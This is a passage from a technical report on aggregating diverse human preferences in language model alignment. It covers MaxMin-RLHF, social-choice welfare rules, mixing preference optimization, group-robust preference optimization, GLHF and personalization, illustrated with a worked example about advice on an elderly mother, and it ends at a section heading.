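$$\max_\pi\;\Big\{\min_g V_g(\pi) \;-\; \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}]\Big\}$$

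where $V_g(\pi)$ is again group $g$'s average reward, taken over all prompts. Each training step has three parts:

1. Estimate $V_g$ for every group under the current policy.
2. Find the group with the lowest value.
3. Make one update with proximal policy optimization, using only that group's reward model and the KL penalty.

In the dispute over the elderly mother, suppose that advice to take her in is worth 3 to country A and 0 to B, a care home is worth 0 to A and 3 to B, and paid help at home is worth 2 to both. A policy that recommends taking her in 80% of the time and each of the other options 10% gives A an average reward of 2.6 and B 0.5. B's average is lower, so the next update uses B's rewards and makes the care home and paid help more likely. If the care home becomes too common, A falls below B, and the updates switch to A's rewards. Updates using either country's rewards make paid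 help more likely, and if the KL penalty is weak, the policy ends up recommending it almost always.

A compromise doesn't always score highest under the max-min objective. If home help were worth only 1 to each country, a policy that recommended the two extremes equally often would score higher, because it would give each country an average of 1.5. Half the users in each country would then get the advice that their country likes least.

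The switching also makes training less stable. When two groups have nearly equal rewards, an update for one can leave the other with the lowest reward, and the next update then partly undoes the first.

### The impossibility theorem

Chakraborty and colleagues motivate the method with a theorem about what a single pooled reward costs a minority. They measure the cost by an *alignment gap*. Let $F_g(\pi) = V_g(\pi) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}]$ be the usual training objective with group $g$'s own rewards, let $\pi_g^*$ be the policy that maximizes it, and let $\pi_{\text{pool}}$ be the policy from pooled training. The theorem states that

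$$F_g(\pi_g^*) - F_g(\pi_{\text{pool}}) \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda}{64\,\beta^2 L}\cdot\frac{\epsilon_g\,(1-\alpha_g)}{D^2}$$

The bound grows as the group's share of the comparisons, $\alpha_g$, shrinks and as its distinctiveness, $\epsilon_g$, rises. Distinctiveness is how much further the group's choice probabilities are from those of some comparison group than any other group's are. Distance here is total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. A smaller $\beta$ also raises the bound, because the policy then follows the rewards more closely. In the bound, $D$ is the largest size of an answer's feature vector, $\lambda$ measures how much the features vary in the direction where they vary least, and $1/L$ is a lower bound on the probability that the policies give to any answer.

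The earlier case shows where the first two factors come from. In that case, 80% of A and 20% of B prefer taking the mother in, and A supplied 90% of the comparisons. The groups' preference rates differ by 0.6, and the pooled win rate of 74% is 0.06 from A's rate and 0.54 from B's. Each group's distance from the pooled rate is the distance between the groups multiplied by the *other* group's share of the comparisons. The proof converts this distance into a difference between rewards, and that difference into a gap between policies.

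Several details weaken the result. The difference between rewards enters the gap squared, but the last line of the printed proof leaves $\epsilon_g(1-\alpha_g)$ unsquared. The argument supports only the smaller quantity $\epsilon_g^2(1-\alpha_g)^2$, which for country B is 0.29 instead of 0.54. The proof also assumes that some reward model reproduces the pooled choice probabilities exactly, and Shirali and colleagues showed that a mixture of groups can make this impossible with three or more answers. Finally, $L$ is very large for a language model because almost every possible string has a probability close to zero, so the bound gives little idea of the gap's size.

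If a minority is split into two groups with identical preferences, neither group is further from the rest than the other, so by the definition of distinctiveness $\epsilon_g$ is no longer positive for either. The theorem then gives no bound for them, even though the people and the policy have not changed.

The more important limit concerns what the gap measures. Substituting the exact solution of the RLHF objective into $F_g$ gives a simple identity for any policy $\pi$:

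$$F_g(\pi_g^*) - F_g(\pi) \;=\; \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_g^*]$$

A group has no gap only if the policy is the one that training on that group alone would produce. If two groups have different best policies, every group-blind policy therefore leaves at least one of them with a gap, whether it was trained on a pooled reward or with MaxMin-RLHF. A max-min objective can change how large the gaps are and which groups have them, but only a group-conditioned policy can close them all. Chakraborty and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they note that learning several reward models does not yet solve the problem, because the aim is still one model for everyone. They justify choosing the minimum by appealing to ethics and social choice theory, not to the theorem.

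### The egalitarian argument and its critics

Chakraborty and colleagues take the rule from the economist Amartya Sen's *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970). The rule's best-known defence is in the philosopher John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what place in it they would have. He rejected Harsanyi's assumption of an equal chance of being anyone. He argued that people behind the veil would have no basis for such odds, that they would care more about a decent minimum than about gains above it, and that some positions would be intolerable. He concluded that they would make the worst position as good as possible.

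In *On Economic Inequality* (1973), Sen gave a further reason to distrust the sum of utilities. He described a person with a disability who gets half as much utility as someone else from any given income. Dividing income to maximize total utility gives the disabled person less, because at equal incomes an extra pound adds more to the other person's utility. Maximizing an average of group rewards can likewise favour a group whose satisfaction is easy to raise over one that is badly served and hard to help.

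But maximizing the minimum can greatly reduce the average. Suppose one answer gives 99% of users a reward of 10 and the rest a reward of 1, while another gives everyone 1.1. The max-min objective picks the second, which lowers the average from 9.91 to 1.1 to give one user in a hundred an extra 0.1. Harsanyi objected in 1975 that nobody lives this way. A person who always guarded against the worst outcome would refuse to fly to a much better job in another city because the plane might crash.

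Rawls's defenders can answer that he meant the principle for the basic institutions of a society, where the worst position may be intolerable, and not for small decisions. That defense is weaker for MaxMin-RLHF, which applies the same rule to both medical advice and jokes. More practically, such lopsided choices may be rare, since a language model can produce many answers and some of them may suit both sides. In tests with simulated annotators, Chakraborty and colleagues found that the minority gained while the majority lost little or nothing. But they chose the simulated tastes themselves, so the tests don't show how often real groups can be reconciled.

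Maximizing the lowest group reward also fails when one group's reward is always the lowest and barely changes with the policy. Changes in the other groups' rewards then don't affect the minimum, so training optimizes only the KL penalty and returns the reference policy. Careless annotators could cause this if they end up in a cluster of their own, because their choices fit a nearly flat reward. Sen's remedy for ignoring everyone but the worst-off was *leximin*, which compares the worst-off first and, if they do equally well under both options, compares the second worst-off, and so on.

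Another objection is that protecting the worst-off group doesn't protect the worst-off person. Suppose nine of a group's ten members get a reward of 5 and the tenth gets 0, while everyone in another group gets 3. The groups average 4.5 and 3, so max-min training favors the second group, even if that makes the person at 0 worse off. Chakraborty and colleagues state the egalitarian rule for individuals but take the minimum over groups.

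Clustering by choices weakens this objection, because people in one cluster have similar preferences and so should get similar rewards from the same answer. This need not hold for demographic groups. Rawls also compared representative positions rather than individuals, but he identified the least advantaged by how little they had, whereas MaxMin-RLHF groups people by what they like. Treating each person as a group would meet the objection in principle, but each person's reward would be a noisy estimate, and the lowest of a thousand such estimates is quite likely to be low because of the noise.

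Averages over prompts can also hide bad treatment. Since $V_g$ covers all prompts, good answers about cooking can make up for bad ones about ageing parents. Zhong and colleagues prevent this by taking the minimum across groups on each prompt and then averaging, but this can leave every group worse off. Suppose that on one prompt an answer is worth 10 to country A and 0 to country B, on another prompt an answer is worth 0 to A and 10 to B, and on both prompts a compromise is worth 4 to each. Maximizing the minimum of the averages selects the first two answers, which give each country an average of 5. Maximizing the average of the per-prompt minimums selects the compromises, which give each country 4.

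### Between the average and the minimum

The choice isn't limited to these two rules. Zhong and colleagues start from six conditions on a welfare function. For example, it must treat parties alike, it must not let parties who are unaffected by a choice influence that choice, and it must not count a transfer from a better-off party to a worse-off one as a loss if the transfer narrows the gap between them. A theorem in social choice theory shows that every rule meeting all six belongs to one family. For positive utilities $u_1,\dots,u_M$,

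$$W_\rho(u_1,\dots,u_M) = \begin{cases}\sum_g u_g^{\rho} & 0<\rho\le 1\\[2pt] \prod_g u_g & \rho = 0\\[2pt] -\sum_g u_g^{\rho} & \rho<0\end{cases}$$

At $\rho = 1$ this is the utilitarian sum, and at $\rho = 0$ it is the Nash product. As $\rho$ falls towards minus infinity, the result depends more and more on the lowest utility. The parameter $\rho$ therefore sets how much a developer will give up elsewhere to help those with low utility. Park and colleagues also derive their rules for combining rewards from six axioms of social choice theory.

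Three answers are enough to separate the main rules:

| Answer | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 10 | 1 | **5.5** | 10 | 1 |
| $y$ | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | **18** | 3 |
| $z$ | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | **4** |

If all of group 2's rewards triple, as might happen just because its annotators chose more consistently, the average switches from $x$ to $z$ and the minimum switches from $z$ to $y$. The product still picks $y$, because tripling one group's rewards triples every product. The main attraction of the Nash rule is that no group gains influence from the scale of its rewards.

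The product and the minimum need a zero point for each group's reward, which comparisons don't supply. Zhong and colleagues set it at the group's reward for the worst possible answer to the prompt, and mention the reward under a reference policy as an alternative. With the worst answer as zero, and if the policy may randomize between answers, the Nash solution guarantees each of $M$ groups at least $1/M$ of the distance between its worst and best outcomes. But a developer must then know how much each group dislikes its worst answer, so the proofs require data that cover those answers as well as the good ones. The utilitarian rule needs data only on the answers that the best policy gives. Developers usually draw the answers for comparison from a fairly competent model, so data on very bad answers may be scarce.

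To account for limited data, Zhong and colleagues optimize a pessimistic estimate of welfare. They compute a range of plausible reward functions for each group, score each policy by its lowest welfare under any of these functions, and pick the policy with the highest score. For all three rules, the shortfall from the best achievable welfare shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, but their bound on it also includes a factor of $M$ because errors from different groups add up. For the product, they prove that the chosen answers are nearly Pareto efficient, meaning that no other answer would raise one group's reward by more than a small percentage without lowering another's.

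Their "leximin" rule is computed as the plain minimum. It never compares the second-lowest group, so it would score an answer worth 4 and 5 to two groups the same as one worth 4 and 4.

It is less clear how often the choice of rule matters in practice. In 2022, Bakker and colleagues trained a language model to find agreement among people with different views. Zhong and colleagues report that the utilitarian, Nash and leximin rules produced similar average ratings in that study, and similar results for the participants who dissented most. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the particular data. Their own introductory example also separates the rules less than it seems to. Half of a population ranks $A$ first and $B$ last, the other half does the opposite, and both halves value a compromise $C$ almost as much as their favourite. All three rules pick $C$. The example is meant to show that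 pooling can't distinguish the answers, but this holds only if people never make errors. If people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, and $C$ is worth 0.9 where the favourite is worth 1 and the last choice 0, then $C$ beats each of the others 59% of the time, and the pooled reward ranks it first.

Any explicit rule also gives people a reason to misreport. Under a max-min objective, a group gains control of the training by appearing badly served. Park and colleagues point to online ratings, where users give extreme scores to pull the total towards their own view. They propose asking annotators for a *probabilistic opinion*, a set of percentages over several answers instead of a single choice. For example, someone might give three answers 60%, 30% and 10%. If the percentages follow the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two options, the first answer's reward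 is $\log 2$, or about 0.7, above the second's. One response therefore shows how strongly someone prefers an answer as well as how they rank them. Park and colleagues show that, under this model, their way of pooling opinions is equivalent to combining rewards.

Park and colleagues borrow from auction theory to encourage annotators to report their percentages truthfully. In their model, each annotator wants the combined opinion to be close to their own and bears a cost that depends on the reports. The costs are designed so that telling the truth is the best strategy whatever the others report, and the combined opinion maximizes total welfare. This guarantee depends on annotators caring about the outcome in the way the model assumes, but a contractor paid per comparison may care much more about finishing quickly.

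### Mixing separately trained policies

MaxMin-RLHF takes a lot of compute because it needs several reward models and a reinforcement learning procedure that uses all of them. Mixing preference optimization, introduced in *MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025), avoids most of this computation. It takes policies already tuned for one preference each, for example with DPO, and combines them without further reinforcement learning.

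The method relies on a second way of writing the max-min objective. The smallest of several numbers is also the smallest weighted average of them, so a minimum over groups is the same as a minimum over weights $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_K$ that are non-negative and sum to one. A minimax theorem then allows the order of the two optimizations to be swapped:

$$\max_\pi \min_k V_k(\pi) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}] \;=\; \min_{\lambda}\,\max_\pi \sum_k \lambda_k V_k(\pi) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}]$$

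The max-min policy is therefore also the best policy for a particular weighted average. A utilitarian chooses the weights in advance, while the max-min rule uses whichever weights make the best achievable average lowest. For any fixed weights the inner problem is ordinary RLHF, whose solution is a geometric mixture of the separate policies:

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x,\lambda)}\prod_k \pi_k(y\mid x)^{\lambda_k}$$

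Such a mixture favours answers that are reasonably probable under every policy. Suppose a policy tuned for country A gives a probability of 65% to taking the mother in, 30% to home help and 5% to a care home, while country B's policy gives them 5%, 30% and 65%. With equal weights, the mixture gives home help 45% and each of the others 27%. Ordinary averaging would leave home help at 30%.

Wang and colleagues show that the max-min weights minimize the average of $\log Z(x,\lambda)$ over prompts. Their algorithm starts from equal weights. It repeatedly draws a prompt and a batch of answers from the reference policy, estimates how $\log Z$ would change with each weight, and scales each weight up or down accordingly. The algorithm updates only the $K$ weights and keeps the language models fixed.

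Before taking the minimum, Wang and colleagues normalize the rewards, because otherwise a reward that is lower than the others for every answer would alone decide the result. On each prompt, they subtract $\beta\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\exp(r_k/\beta)]$ from each reward, which leaves $\beta\log(\pi_k/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the implicit reward of DPO. With the normalized rewards, the quantity for each group becomes $-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi\|\pi_k]$, which is minus the alignment gap from the impossibility theorem. Mixing preference optimization therefore minimizes the largest gap, whereas MaxMin-RLHF with unnormalized rewards maximizes the lowest reward. A group with modest rewards under any policy may have the lowest reward but a small gap, in which case the two methods will favour different groups.

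In their largest experiment, Wang and colleagues tuned Qwen 2.5-7B separately for helpful, harmless and humorous answers and compared three ways of combining these aims. The groups here are qualities of an answer, not sets of people. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged each result against the reference model.

| KL penalty | Method | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous | Lowest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
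| $\beta=0.1$ | Mixing preference optimization | 46.3% | 53.1% | 54.1% | 46.3% | 51.2% |
| | Reward Soups | 44.8% | 59.4% | 56.4% | 44.8% | 53.5% |
| | MaxMin-RLHF | 44.6% | 56.1% | 51.4% | 44.6% | 50.7% |
| $\beta=0.5$ | Mixing preference optimization | 54.9% | 53.1% | 57.1% | 53.1% | 55.0% |
| | Reward Soups | 51.9% | 53.7% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 51.9% |
| | MaxMin-RLHF | 46.1% | 53.8% | 54.8% | 46.1% | 51.6% |

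Reward Soups combines the separately tuned models with equal weights. With the weaker penalty, mixing preference optimization had a lowest win rate 1.5 points higher than Reward Soups but an average 2.4 points lower, a small example of the trade-off that worries critics of maximizing the minimum. All three methods also lost to the reference model on helpfulness at that setting. With the stronger penalty, mixing preference optimization was ahead on both measures.

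The comparison with MaxMin-RLHF does not isolate the effect of how each method combines its training signals, because the signals also differ. MaxMin-RLHF trained on three publicly available reward models, while the separate policies learned from subsets of the HH-RLHF dataset. The learned weight for humour was close to zero, which Wang and colleagues explain by noting that the harmless policy already scored well enough on humour. A max-min rule can therefore give a preference no weight when serving the others also satisfies it.

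Combining policies after training requires less training but takes more memory, since all the separate models must stay available, and adding a preference means finding the weights again. The formula mixes the probabilities of whole answers, but a language model writes one token at a time, and mixing the models token by token only approximates the formula. Wang and colleagues also assume that developers already know which preference each labeler holds, and leave unobserved preferences to future work. Without that knowledge, developers would first need something like the clustering step of MaxMin-RLHF, with the same uncertainty about how many groups there are.

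## Group-robust preference optimization and policies that know the user's group

MaxMin-RLHF and mixing preference optimization each produce a group-blind policy. Group-robust preference optimization, which Ramesh and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds the group's name to the prompt, so the trained model can answer each group differently. It needs no reward models because it uses each group's DPO loss directly. It also gives more weight to groups with high losses, but including the group's name in the prompt can help a minority more than this weighting does.

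### Weighting groups by their losses

Let $\mathcal{D}_g$ hold the comparisons from group $g$, with the group's name or a short description added to every prompt. The group's loss $\mathcal{L}_g(\pi)$ is the usual DPO loss on these comparisons, the average of $-\log\sigma(\beta h_\pi)$ with

$$h_\pi = \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x,g)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x,g)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x,g)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x,g)}$$

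Before training, the policy equals the reference policy, so $h_\pi$ is zero and every group has a loss of $\log 2$, or about 0.69, the same as predicting each choice by tossing a coin. Ramesh and colleagues minimize the largest group loss, which they rewrite with group weights, as mixing preference optimization does for the lowest reward:

$$\min_\pi \max_g \mathcal{L}_g(\pi) \;=\; \min_\pi\,\max_{\lambda}\,\sum_{g=1}^{K}\lambda_g\,\mathcal{L}_g(\pi)$$

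where the weights $\lambda_g$ are non-negative and sum to one. This is a zero-sum game. One player chooses the policy to lower the weighted loss, and the other chooses the weights to raise it. Each training step makes a small move for both players:

1. Draw one comparison at random from the whole dataset, so that a group with $N_g$ of the $N$ comparisons comes up with probability $N_g/N$. Let $\ell$ be the DPO loss on that comparison.
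2. Multiply the group's weight $\lambda_g$ by $\exp(s\,\ell\,N/N_g)$, where $s$ sets how fast the weights move, then rescale all the weights so that they sum to one.
3. Take a DPO gradient step on the comparison, multiplied by $\lambda_g N/N_g$.

The factor $N/N_g$ corrects for group size. A group with a tenth of the data comes up in one step out of ten, and the algorithm counts each of its comparisons ten times. Over many steps, a group's influence depends on its weight, not on how many comparisons it supplied.

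The weights accumulate past losses. Suppose two groups start with equal weights, their average losses stay at 0.3 and 0.7, and $s$ is 0.1. After 50 steps, the ratio of their weights is typically about $e^{0.1\times 0.4\times 50}$, or 7.4, which gives the group with the higher loss 88% of the weight. The shift continues until the losses are equal or the other group has almost no weight. MaxMin-RLHF bases each update entirely on whichever group currently scores lowest. Neither weighting can help a group whose loss is high only because its own members disagree.

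Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that attending only to the worst group can harm the average. They therefore offer a blended objective,

$$(1-\chi)\sum_g \mu_g\,\mathcal{L}_g(\pi) \;+\; \chi\,\max_g \mathcal{L}_g(\pi)$$

with fixed weights $\mu_g$ and a number $\chi$ between 0 and 1. At $\chi=0$ the objective is an ordinary weighted average, and at $\chi=1$ it is the worst-group loss. In between, the total weight on a group is $(1-\chi)\mu_g+\chi\lambda_g$, which never falls below $(1-\chi)\mu_g$. With four groups, equal $\mu_g$ and $\chi=0.5$, every group keeps between 12.5% and 62.5% of the weight. They leave open how a developer should choose $\chi$.

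### The squared-loss variant

DPO has a weakness when each pair of answers has only one label. If the label favours $y_w$, the loss keeps falling as the policy makes $y_l$ rarer, right down to a probability of zero, and the KL penalty doesn't stop it. Identity preference optimization (IPO), which Azar and co-authors introduced in 2023, replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{IPO}}_g(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}_g}\Big[\Big(h_\pi - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\Big]$$

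The loss sets a target for $h_\pi$ and penalizes the policy for landing above or below it. If a share $P$ of comparisons favours one of two answers, the best value of $h_\pi$ for that answer is $(2P-1)/(2\beta)$. In the earlier case of a 60% majority with $\beta=0.1$, DPO favours the more popular answer by 58 to 1, while IPO favours it by only $e^1$, or about 2.7 to 1.

GR-IPO uses this loss in the worst-group objective. If training changes only the model's last layer, minimizing the loss for fixed group weights becomes a weighted least-squares regression, which has an exact solution. The algorithm can then alternate between updating the group weights and solving the regression. Ramesh and colleagues used GR-IPO to train a language model on survey answers from five countries.

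### What the convergence proof covers

After $T$ steps, the expected gap between the worst-group loss that the algorithm reaches and the lowest one possible shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. Ramesh and colleagues bound it by

$$2\sqrt{\frac{10}{T}\cdot\frac{N}{\min_g N_g}\Big(B_\Theta^2B_\nabla^2 + K B_\ell^2\ln K\Big)}$$

where $B_\Theta$ limits the size of the model's adjustable parameters, $B_\nabla$ limits how steeply the loss changes with them, and $B_\ell$ limits the loss itself. Halving the bound takes four times as many steps. Small groups also slow convergence. With four groups, the bound is five times larger when the smallest supplies 1% of the data than when all four supply equal amounts. Drawing every group equally often would replace the factor $N/\min_g N_g$ with $K$, which is never larger, but Ramesh and colleagues chose to draw in proportion to size because it was numerically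 more stable.

The proof assumes that the loss is a convex function of the parameters. This holds if developers train only the last layer, but not if they train the whole network, as they often do. The guarantee applies to the average of the parameters over all steps, whereas the algorithm in the paper returns the parameters from the last step. The guarantee covers only the loss on the training comparisons, so it does not limit how badly the policy predicts a group's future choices.

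### When the weights make no difference

Group $g$'s loss depends only on the answers that the policy gives when $g$'s name is in the prompt. If $\alpha_g$ is again the group's share of the comparisons, the pooled DPO loss on prompts that carry the name is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pool}}(\pi) = \sum_g \alpha_g\,\mathcal{L}_g\big(\pi(\cdot\mid\cdot,g)\big)$$

Suppose that the model has unlimited capacity, so changing its answers for country A leaves its answers for country B untouched. The sum then splits into one separate problem per group. Let $m_g$ be the lowest loss that any policy could achieve on group $g$. The pooled solution $\hat\pi$ reaches $m_g$ for every group at once, whatever the shares $\alpha_g$. No policy can do better than $m_g$ on any group, so for every policy $\pi$

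$$\max_g \mathcal{L}_g(\pi)\;\ge\;\max_g m_g \;=\;\max_g \mathcal{L}_g(\hat\pi)$$

Pooled training therefore already minimizes the worst-group loss. However, minimizing the worst-group loss does not always minimize the pooled loss, because a policy can serve every other group worse than it could as long as their losses stay below the maximum.

The case of the elderly mother shows how much the name contributes. Suppose again that 80% of A and 20% of B prefer taking her in, that A supplied 90% of the comparisons, and that comparisons are plentiful. The groups' losses on this pair are:

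| Objective | Group's name in the prompt | A's loss | B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | No | 0.51 | 1.14 |
| Worst-group | No | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Pooled | Yes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Worst-group | Yes | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When the model isn't given the group's name, the worst-group objective helps B by predicting even odds for everyone, which hurts A. Adding the name helps B much more without hurting A, and the choice of objective then makes no difference. A fair test of the weights must therefore give the baseline the group's name too, as Ramesh and colleagues did in their test on survey answers.

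Ramesh and colleagues prove that when the policy receives the group's name, maximizing the lowest value of $V_g(\pi)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ across groups has the same solution as ordinary RLHF, because one policy can give every group its own optimum. In the conference version of their paper, they say that naively applying group robustness to this objective brings no benefit, and they minimize the largest group loss instead. But a policy with unlimited capacity can also minimize each group's loss separately. MaxMin-RLHF avoids this problem because its policy doesn't receive the group's name, so a change that helps one group can hurt another.

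In real models, the group weights can matter when capacity or data are limited. If all groups share a few adjustable parameters, a change that helps one group can hurt another, and the weights determine how training resolves the conflict. When data are limited, a large network could memorize every group's labels and drive all the training losses close to zero without learning to predict new choices. To predict well for a small group, it must use what it learned from the others, and the weights affect what it learns before training stops.

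Ramesh and colleagues state a narrower limitation: their method has no significant advantage when groups supply similar amounts of data and are equally difficult to learn. In that case no group falls behind, so the weights stay nearly equal. The splitting argument implies a broader limitation, because even very unequal groups gain nothing from the weights if the model can fit each group separately. The paper's simulated tests were far from that situation, with two groups sharing four parameters and only 300 comparisons.

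### Holding each group to its own best result

A low worst-group loss doesn't guarantee that every group gets an answer close to the best it could have had. Brodkey and colleagues make this point about group-robust preference optimization and propose Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), which instead limits how far every group falls short of its own best result. GLHF handles one prompt with a fixed list of $m$ candidate answers. Each person in the training data makes a single comparison, and the developers know which groups that person belongs to.

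The main difficulty is that groups may overlap. A 70-year-old in country B belongs to both the country B group and the over-65 group, but can receive only one distribution of answers. If the groups were disjoint, developers could run Nash learning separately on each. Developers could make the groups disjoint by treating every combination of memberships as its own group, but ten yes-or-no attributes give 1,024 combinations, many with hardly any members.

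GLHF instead keeps one distribution of answers and one weight per group, and gives each user a weighted average of the distributions of the groups they belong to. Training goes through the following steps for each new user:

1. Draw one answer from the average that this user would currently receive and another at random from the remaining answers, and ask the user to choose.
2. Score the two answers. If the user's current average gives the winner probability $p_w$ and the loser $p_l$, the winner scores $p_l/(p_w+p_l)$ and the loser $-p_w/(p_w+p_l)$.
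3. In every group that contains the user, move the distribution towards the winner. Raise the group's weight if its distribution has a positive average score, and lower it if the score is negative.

Suppose the user's current average gives the winner a probability of 20% and the loser 60%. The winner scores 0.75 and the loser −0.25, so the average scores $0.2\times0.75-0.6\times0.25=0$, as it always does. A group whose distribution gives the winner 50% and the loser 20% scores 0.325 and gains weight, because it would have served this user better. The algorithm also keeps every distribution within a fixed KL divergence of the reference policy. The final policy is the average of the policies from all rounds.

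To state the guarantee, take any fixed distribution of answers that stays within the KL limit and compare it with the learned policy among the members of group $g$. Its margin is the chance that a member prefers its answer minus the chance that the member prefers the policy's answer. With high probability, no such distribution has a margin above

$$\varepsilon_g = 8\sqrt{\frac{(m-1)H}{T p_g}} + \frac{8(m-1)H}{T p_g}$$

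in any group. Here $T$ is the number of comparisons and $p_g$ is the group's share of the population. $H$ is the KL limit plus terms that grow only with the logarithm of the number of groups and of the required confidence, and even more slowly with $T$. Adding groups is therefore cheap, but small groups are expensive, since a group with 5% of the population needs about 20 times as many comparisons overall as a group that includes everyone.

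The formula's constants are large. With four answers, six groups, a KL limit of 0.5 and 95% confidence, it requires about 190,000 comparisons from a group's own members to reduce the margin to 0.1 for a single prompt. This is a worst-case figure, and far fewer comparisons may be enough in practice. GLHF did better than a single shared distribution in a test on coffee ratings from about 3,000 people. But a language model has to handle an unlimited range of prompts, each with many possible answers, and the theory does not cover how learning would carry over from one prompt to another.

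### Why agreement within a group helps

To relate comparisons to welfare, Brodkey and colleagues reuse the inequality that Gölz and colleagues applied to Nash learning. They average it within each group and use that group's best fixed distribution as the benchmark. If individuals choose by the Bradley-Terry model with the same sharpness $\eta$, the bound on every group's distortion approaches $D(\eta)$ as the number of comparisons grows. This is the same bound that Nash learning has for the whole population. If group membership carries no information about preferences, no method can guarantee distortion below $D(\eta)$.

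The bound improves when a group's members agree. Let $W_g^*$ be the average utility that group $g$ gets from its best fixed distribution, and let $R_g$ be how much more its members would get on average if each received their personal favourite. Apart from an error that vanishes with more comparisons, the group's welfare under GLHF satisfies

$$W_g(\pi)\;\ge\;W_g^* - \big(D(\eta)-1\big)R_g$$

At a sharpness of 4.6, $D(\eta)$ is about 2.34. If a group's best fixed distribution is worth 0.8 and its members' favourites are worth 0.85 on average, then $R_g$ is 0.05 and the group gets at least 0.73, so its distortion is at most 1.09. The general bound guarantees the group only 0.34.

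The general bound allows for comparisons that don't show how strongly people feel. If everyone in a group has the same favourite answer, nobody gains when the policy gives a different one, so there are no gains to weigh against the losses. This argument requires that the policy can give the favourite. If the KL limit keeps that answer rare, $R_g$ stays above zero even in a unanimous group.

A group-conditioned policy can also do better than any fixed distribution. Suppose two groups are equally common, and each values its own favourite answer at 1 and the other group's favourite at 0. Any fixed distribution over the two answers yields an average value of 0.5, but a policy that gives each group its favourite yields 1, so its distortion for the population is 0.5.

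When groups overlap, good results for every group don't guarantee a good result for the population. Brodkey and colleagues describe three equally common types of user who all value one answer at 1 and another at 0. One group contains the first and second types, and the other contains the second and third. If a policy gives the good answer only to the second type, each group gets half of the possible value, but the population gets only a third, because the second type counts in both groups. Developers can prevent this by adding a group that contains everyone.

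The advantage over a group-blind policy depends on these group guarantees, because ordinary RLHF may lose less average welfare than the earlier exponential bound suggested. Brodkey and colleagues cite a 2026 proof by Oko and co-authors that RLHF with truncated rewards has distortion of order $\eta$ when developers draw both compared answers from the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues had left this case open.

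### The argument for personalization

Knowing the individual user might help more than knowing only their group. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that pooled training serves an "average user" who may not exist, and that a user's mismatches with the majority add up across traits. If 60% of users share the majority preference on each of directness, formality and level of detail, and these preferences are independent, a model that follows the majority matches only about 22% of users on all three.

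She also draws on Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no method of combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. She acknowledges that the theorem's formal conditions don't carry over directly to RLHF, and concludes from it only that no way of combining preferences is neutral between values. She thinks personalization avoids much of the conflict, because users with minority tastes gain and nobody else loses. The splitting argument supports this when capacity and data are plentiful, but data from any one person are rarely plentiful.

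Gârbacea answers the practical objection with techniques that store a small set of extra weights for each user, and notes that one system serves thousands of these sets from a single GPU. She also reports that personalized models score 15–30% higher than models without personalization on LaMP, a benchmark of personalized language tasks. These results are evidence that models can adapt to individuals, but they don't show how a model should answer when users disagree about values.

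Some answers should be the same for everyone. If every user gets a model that behaves differently, auditors and regulators have no common behaviour to examine. Personalized answers might also confirm what each user already believes. Gârbacea accepts part of this objection and proposes "bounded personalization", which limits adaptation according to whether an answer affects people other than the user. A model could adapt its style, tone and level of detail freely, but adapt on value-laden topics only with safeguards. Factual accuracy and protection of third parties would stay the same whatever the user prefers.

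The question about the elderly mother is hard to place on either side of that line. Whether to take her in or find a care home is a question of values on which countries may differ, but the advice affects her as well as the user. Someone also has to set the bounds, and people disagree about those too. Gârbacea suggests open deliberation and procedures for contesting the result, and compares this to how legal systems make rules among people with different values. For the common answers, developers therefore still need a way to combine preferences.

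**Membership may be unknown or sensitive.** Group-rob­ust preference optimization and GLHF both need the user's group when the model answers, not just during training. Users may be unwilling to give their religion or age, and a system that guesses will sometimes be wrong. Suppose A and B are equally common and the system identifies the country correctly 75% of the time. Among users it places in A, only 65% prefer taking the mother in, instead of 80%, so the margin over an even split falls from 30 points to 15. When the system has no other information about a user, GLHF lets it fall back on a group that includes everyone.

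Privacy can still be at risk when a system doesn't ask for sensitive information. Gârbacea warns that systems can infer political views, health conditions or sexual orientation from apparently harmless preferences about style and content. A model that adapts to individuals needs more of such preference data than one that uses a country label.

**Using group labels can lead to stereotyping.** In the example, one person in five in each country disagrees with the majority there. Suppose the countries supplied equal numbers of comparisons, only these two answers are possible, and the reference policy is equally likely to give either. A pooled group-blind policy gives each answer half the time, so everyone has an even chance of getting the advice they prefer. With the country in the prompt and $\beta=0.1$, DPO makes the local majority's answer about a million times as likely as the other. The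 share of users who get the advice they prefer rises from 50% to 80%, but the dissenters in both countries almost never get theirs. With the squared loss, the ratio is only about 20 to 1.

Smaller groups and individual profiles would reduce this problem, but they require more data about each person. Gârbacea proposes letting users see what a system has inferred about them, correct or delete it, and override it with their own preferences. A user in A who wants to find a care home could then say so, and the system would prioritize that statement over what it had learned about A.

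## When pooled and group-wise training choose different answers

A group-blind policy can't tailor its answers to each group, so when groups disagree, training determines which answer it favors. Pooled and group-wise objectives can favor opposite answers, as the following example with three countries and two answers shows. The example and its arithmetic are original to this report.

### Counting people and counting countries

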